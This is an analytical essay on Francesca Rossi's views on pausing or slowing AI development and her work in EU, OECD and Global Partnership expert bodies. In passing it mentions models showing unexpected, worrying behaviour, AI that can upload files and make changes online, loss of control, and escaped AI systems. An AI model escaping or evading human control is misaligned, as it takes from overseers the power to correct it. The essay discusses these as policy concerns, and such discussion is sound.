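That argument became prominent on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The signatories wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. They wanted to stop only what they saw as a race towards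 larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general.

Rossi was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. In April 2023 AAAI published a letter offering "a balanced perspective" on progress in AI. Rossi was the first of 19 current, past and incoming AAAI presidents to sign it. The signatories listed benefits, such as AI's part in cancer screening, as well as errors, bias, threats to privacy and misuse. They asked governments to fund research on large models, encourage risk assessment and "insightfully regulate applications".

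Rossi and her colleagues did not mention a pause in the AAAI letter, although people sometimes treat the two letters as opposites. The Future of Life Institute listed one of those colleagues, the former AAAI president Bart Selman, among the prominent signatories of its own letter. The AAAI letter shows that Rossi already wanted governments to regulate applications, but not what she thought of a pause.

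In May, Rossi responded directly to the call for a pause in a World Economic Forum article with Montgomery, *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security* (Montgomery and Rossi, 2023). They called the intentions behind the pause "undoubtedly good" but thought its supporters had missed a fundamental point: "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions". Montgomery used the same words in her Senate testimony that month, so Rossi and IBM shared a position on this subject. Montgomery and Rossi also argued that responsible training improves AI systems, and that people should not neglect the faults of existing systems to concentrate on future ones. A blanket pause, along with falling investment in AI ethics, would "only lead to additional harm and setbacks", they wrote.

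They did not explain how a pause would cause that harm. The proposal did not cover existing products or smaller models, so companies could have kept repairing them, and ethics teams would have had more time for that work. The claim about control is an even weaker reply, because the signatories were mostly worried about the systems that would come after GPT-4, and control over present systems is little evidence that later ones can be controlled. Later reporting has also weakened the claim. In September 2026 Il Post reported that OpenAI had disclosed unexpected and worrying behaviour in some of its models, and noted that a model is harder to control once it can upload files and make changes online.

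Rossi made a better argument in Cannes. According to Wodecki, she and LeCun had no objection to regulating deployments and products, but thought that restricting research could make it harder to improve safety. Rossi said that AI research "is a tool to mitigate the risk of AI". In her memorandum to the Italian parliament, she explains that researchers are trying to overcome the technical limits behind some of the risks.

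A ban on all AI research would be foolish for the reason Rossi gave, but the pause would have stopped only the largest training runs. Those runs are also a kind of research, and they can produce new dangers along with new knowledge. Work on making models reliable reduces risk, and the people who called for a pause wanted more of it.

On the Cannes panel, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy, said that humanity had already decided to handle some technologies with special care, such as human cloning and open-source nuclear research. Rossi replied that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, whereas people can apply AI in many ways. She is right that AI as a whole is not like a bomb, but governments regulate the wider nuclear technology too. They license power stations and control enriched uranium because waiting for someone to choose the dangerous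 application would be reckless.

### Is a slowdown possible?

By 2026, AI companies themselves were calling for a slower pace. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and that progress would still seem fast (Modica, 2026, *Bisogna rallentare l’AI*). He wanted to avoid losing control of the systems, according to Il Post's *Ora i capi delle aziende di AI vogliono rallentare*.

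The 2023 letter proposed a pause of fixed length. Under the measures now being discussed, according to Il Post, companies would instead announce when they were about to train an experimental model and set a level of capability at which they would halt for further checks. Amodei also wanted outsiders to examine how a company trains its models, from an early stage. All of this would be voluntary because the Trump administration opposed new rules. The companies also compete fiercely with one another.

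On 26 November 2026, Rossi responded at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile, ma si può integrare la governance* (Pulcini, 2026) quotes her as saying that "Stopping or slowing a global process is impossible". Zazoom's *Rallentare lo sviluppo dell’Ai è impossibile ma si può integrare la governance* (2026) includes a little more of her reasoning. She said that some people may agree to slow down and others will not, and that slowing the development of new capabilities means thinking of it as separate from the development of governance. She would instead build governance into the development process.

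Her doubt about coordination is reasonable. If the leading companies slow down and their rivals do not, the leaders gain about as much time as the rivals take to catch up, and must then resume or fall behind. President Trump objected to Amodei's appeal on similar grounds, saying that a slower pace would favour China.

Still, "impossible" is too strong. A few months' delay at the frontier may be worthwhile even if nobody can sustain it. Il Post mentions a proposal to limit how much computing power a company may use to train a model, which a government could impose without any agreement among companies. The limit would bind only companies within that government's reach, so a worldwide slowdown would require at least a deal between the United States and China. That deal would be very hard to reach, but Rossi herself thinks the rival powers have enough shared interests to agree on technical standards.

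Rossi's point about governance works well against a pause that does nothing except halt development, but hardly anyone has proposed one. Six months of such a pause would produce no safety tests, and regulators learn a good deal from examining real systems. The 2023 signatories also wanted new regulators, audits and protocols. In the 2026 proposals, the checks themselves slow development, because a company would halt training until outsiders had examined its model. If Rossi wants governance inside the development process, she has to say what happens when a model fails a check, since the check has no force unless the developer then waits.

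Rossi's point that technology moves faster than legislatures is also one of the main premises of those who want to slow AI development. She uses it to argue for company rules and standards, while they conclude that the technology should sometimes wait for the law to catch up. She came close to accepting this on a smaller scale in her 2023 memorandum, when she defended wide consultation on AI's risks. She wrote that consultation may seem to slow technological progress but is a faster way to the real goal of human progress, and Amodei could say much the same about testing.

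### Safety and competitiveness

Rossi told Covato in October 2026 that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces that someone has to balance. In Covato's summary, she expects the real competitive advantage in the coming years to come from systems that people can trust, not from the most powerful models.

This is plausible for IBM's customers. A bank that buys a credit tool wants one that will survive an audit, and may well pay more or wait longer for it. Frontier laboratories are in a different position, because much of the harm they worry about would fall on people who never bought anything from them. A laboratory that spends three months on extra tests bears the whole cost of the delay but shares the benefit with everyone. Il Post notes that extensive checks could delay a company's new models more than expected, which would make the checks less worthwhile for the company.

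The claim is also hard to reconcile with her view that a slowdown is impossible. If customers reliably rewarded safety over power, a company could take longer over its models without losing business, and its rivals would have good reason to do the same. Coordination is hard because caution often puts a company at a disadvantage, at least in the short run. A law that imposes the same delay on every competitor can reduce that disadvantage, which is a large part of the case for requiring approval before release.

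## What has Rossi done in the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and other expert bodies?

In 2018, Rossi joined an expert group that advised the European Commission. She joined the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020 and became co-chair of an OECD group on the future of AI in 2023. The bodies' own documents confirm all three roles. Her individual contributions are much harder to identify because these bodies publish as groups and rarely record who argued for what.

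| Body | Rossi's role | Dates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI | Member | From June 2018; she describes two years of work | List of members; her own account |
| Global Partnership, Responsible AI working group | Member, later co-chair | Member in the 2020, 2021 and 2022 reports; co-chair on a later, undated page | Membership lists |
| Global Partnership, Steering Committee | Industry representative | From December 2020; end date unknown | Press report; OECD profile |
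| OECD Expert Group on AI Futures | Co-chair | July 2023 to at least November 2024 | OECD documents |
| OECD Expert Group on Trustworthy AI Investment | Member | Unknown | OECD profile |

According to her World Economic Forum biography, she also co-chairs a Global Partnership group on responsible AI investment. No membership list confirms this, though the group may be the investment group in her OECD profile under another name. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, also lists her as a member of its policy steering committee in *PAI Announces Policy Steering Committee*.

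### The European Commission's expert group

The Commission appointed 52 experts on 14 June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy, as Branigan (2018) reported in *European Commission Appoints Artificial Intelligence Expert Group, Launches AI Alliance*. Rossi told Carnegie Council that the group worked "completely independent of the European Commission", and that fewer than ten of the 52 were AI experts. The others included philosophers, psychologists and consumer advocates.

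In April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which Rossi considers its most influential work. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. The group wanted companies to consider context when applying them. It noted that a bad shopping recommendation raises little ethical concern, unlike a system that helps decide whether a prisoner gets parole. Rossi later made much the same point using films and medical therapy as examples, but there is no evidence that she wrote the guidelines' passage.

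The group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations*, published that June, dealt with law more directly. The group asked for risk-based regulation that would distinguish classes of risk and respond more strongly to more likely or more serious harms. It also asked for a precautionary approach to unacceptable risks and a ban on mass scoring of individuals.

This complicates Rossi's account of where the AI Act's risk levels came from. She is right that the Commission chose the four tiers, but her group had already recommended sorting AI by risk seven months before IBM published its paper on precision regulation for AI. IBM's paper therefore did not introduce the idea to Brussels.

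### The OECD principles

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019. The five principles, which are not legally binding, cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights, democratic values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Under the principles, the people who develop and operate AI should manage risk throughout a system's life, according to their role, the context and their ability to act.

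Hagemann and Leclerc cited the principles in support of precision regulation, and the principles' emphasis on role and context fits IBM's approach. But a system's life includes its design and training, so the principles are equally compatible with imposing duties on developers.

The OECD does not list Rossi among the participants in the expert group that prepared its AI principles. IBM's member was Barry O'Brien, a government affairs executive who served on behalf of the committee that represents business at the OECD. Michael Witbrock of IBM Research contributed to the subgroups. Rossi worked with the OECD later, through a network of AI experts that it formed in 2020.

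### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada led the creation of the Global Partnership, which 15 founding members launched in June 2020. It was meant to turn the OECD principles into practical projects. Under its terms of reference, joining created no legal obligations. Its experts took part as individuals, not for their employers or countries, according to IndiaAI.

After the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) held its first summit in December 2020, ActuIA listed Rossi for "Industry" among the six experts on the partnership's Steering Committee. Five governments held the other seats. According to GPAI, the committee drew up work plans and set up working groups, while a council of ministers had the final decision. Rossi therefore had some influence over what the partnership studied, but there is no public record of how she used it.

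The only work with her name on it is a study from 2020. GPAI's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020) lists her among nine volunteers who supervised the Responsible AI group's first project. They chose The Future Society, a non-profit, from nine bidders to review existing efforts to promote responsible AI. The volunteers discussed drafts with it in October and debated its final recommendations at two meetings in November. The Future Society analysed 30 promising initiatives and made nine recommendations. The report does not separate Rossi's views from those of the other eight volunteers.

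One recommendation was a committee on governance, which could have studied how to certify, assess and audit AI systems. That subject was the closest to IBM's proposals and to Rossi's own experience. But in 2021 the working group focused on climate change and social media, and GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists Rossi on neither project committee. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2022) doesn't list her in the project groups either, though the working group had grown from 30 members to 64 by then.

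The social media project is still relevant to her argument about uses because it examined recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. Such a system learns from what people click, but what it has already shown them influences those clicks, so it can gradually push someone towards harmful content. Studies from outside the companies had produced mixed results. The project team thought this was largely because outsiders could not run experiments that give different groups of users different versions of the system. The team proposed that governments and companies run such experiments together, with New Zealand as the first case.

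Rossi's standard example of a low-risk use is a film recommender. The example still holds, because a film service is much less worrying than a feed that may lead people to terrorist videos. But the project shows why "recommendation" is too broad a category for a regulator, and why someone may need to measure a system's effects over months before deciding how risky it is.

Her working group also published a July 2023 paper, listed on the OECD's *Working Group on Responsible AI* page, whose title calls for detection mechanisms as a condition of releasing the most advanced foundation models. A developer would have to provide a way to detect a model's output before releasing the model, regardless of how people later used it. This rule would apply to the model itself and goes further than IBM's position. There is no evidence that Rossi helped write the paper.

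The partnership's experts were vaguer about regulation in general. In GPAI's 2022 *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, the working group on innovation advised governments to consider "either a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines". The data governance group gave the clearest support for risk-based rules, saying that safeguards for data should increase with the possible effect on other people. Rossi's group listed risk assessments, audits and certification as priorities, and argued that people should ask what happens when a system enters a particular setting, not just whether its answers are correct. Rossi would agree, but the passage cites the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, not her.

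### The 2024 merger and the AI Futures group

In July 2024 the Global Partnership and the OECD announced that they would combine their work on AI. Until then they had been separate bodies with overlapping members and shared principles. The combined partnership kept the Global Partnership's name, was based at the OECD and included the members of both. Reports already planned by the working groups still came out that November, but the OECD warns that member governments did not approve them and that they do not reflect governments' positions.

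The merger also affected the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which Rossi co-chairs. The OECD (2023) set up the group to examine the long-term benefits and risks of AI, including systems that might exceed human abilities across most activities. Her co-chairs are Michael Schönstein, a German government official, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, while Rossi argued against the pause two months before the group first met on 13 July 2023.

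The group's main product is the OECD's November 2024 report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*. It identifies ten priority risks, including more sophisticated cyberattacks, concentration of power and failures in critical systems. Its policy priorities include clearer liability rules, better risk management and "red lines", meaning things nobody should do with AI. Several of the ten risks are among those that rules for individual uses of AI handle worst.

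The group met the same month, directly after a two-day Global Partnership meeting. An official from the partnership's Tokyo centre presented project ideas for 2025 that member governments were reviewing at the time, according to the OECD (2025). The experts also discussed thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a developer would have to act. The OECD had surveyed 166 experts about them and received 45 responses to a public consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and wanted outsiders to be able to verify them.

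Some participants said that thresholds should depend on specific applications in specific sectors, which is close to what Rossi and IBM have argued. But the group meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify the speaker, so outsiders can't know whether Rossi made the point or opposed it.

### Should company employees sit on these bodies?

The main objection to company employees sitting on such bodies is that they help write the rules their employers will have to follow. The best-known case is the Commission's group, whose final 50 members included 23 from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public authorities, according to Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*.

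Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the group, made the accusation in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He wrote that he and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had spent months drafting red lines for AI in Europe. Their examples included autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, the chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked them to drop the word "non-negotiable", and then industry members and others who wanted a more positive document insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. He called the result "ethics washing", although he thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

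This is the account of one member who lost the argument, but the published text supports part of it. The guidelines discuss scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns", not as things to prohibit. But the group asked for a ban on mass scoring two months later, and the AI Act now bans social scoring. The Act does not ban autonomous weapons, because it does not cover military uses. Bergmann's part also shows that company employees did not all take the same side.

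Metzinger did not accuse Rossi personally, and she does not appear to have answered him in public. Her defence of the group's independence covers only its independence from the Commission. In the same conversation with Carnegie Council, she said that IBM's AI Ethics Board, which she co-chairs, supervises the company's partnerships with outside bodies and policymakers, such as the European Commission. This means IBM treated this kind of work as company business, though it doesn't show that IBM told her what to say in the expert group.

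Breton wrote that the Commission checked experts who applied in a personal capacity for conflicts of interest, but chose representatives of organisations for their competence, experience and seniority. It is unclear whether Rossi joined as an individual or as an organisation's representative.

Rossi argues that a company should take part in outside bodies both to listen and to share "our own lessons learned". In October 2026 she told Covato that businesses, scientists and civil society make an essential contribution by keeping international channels open when governments find it harder to talk. Breton gave the more practical reason that the group needed companies of different kinds and sizes to cover research, deployment and business across many sectors.

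Expert bodies need information from companies. The social media researchers, for example, could not measure the effects of recommender systems without the companies that run them. But a body can take evidence from a company without giving its employees a say over what to prohibit. Those employees are most useful on questions such as whether a test works or what an audit costs. Their conflict of interest is most serious when the group decides which products to ban. Experts in the OECD survey also listed conflicts of interest among the difficulties in setting thresholds. The Global Partnership's working group had less of this problem, with 17% of its members from the private sector in 2020 and 10% from industry in 2022, but it also had much less influence on law.

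### Can rival countries agree?

Covato asked Rossi whether competition between the United States and China makes shared rules harder to reach. She replied that dialogue is complex but not impossible, because the rivals share some fears, including escaped AI systems, large cyberattacks and AI that destabilises public information. She expects agreement mainly at the technical level, on international standards, methods of evaluation and testing, and shared safety practices. She named the OECD and the United Nations as places for this work. In her view, technical standards have often overcome political divisions because they meet both sides' practical needs.

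The argument is strongest for testing. Two governments that distrust each other can both want to know whether a model can break into a power grid, and engineers can compare methods without settling who should lead the world in AI. Her claim about information is less convincing because a government may well want to protect its own public debate while disrupting a rival's.

China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership, so those bodies can develop tests among like-minded countries but cannot by themselves produce a deal between China and the United States. Both countries belong to the United Nations and the international standards organisations.

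Discussions in Rossi's OECD group suggest the limits of technical agreement. Some experts there distinguished measuring a risk, a scientific task, from deciding how much risk to tolerate, a matter of values. The survey respondents saw difficulties with both, because reliable measurements are lacking and people disagree about what should happen when a developer crosses a threshold. Standards can help with measurement, but American and Chinese officials could accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the developer may release the model. However, neither government is likely to accept a limit unless it can check that the other observes it, so even a political deal would depend on the kind of technical work Rossi recommends.
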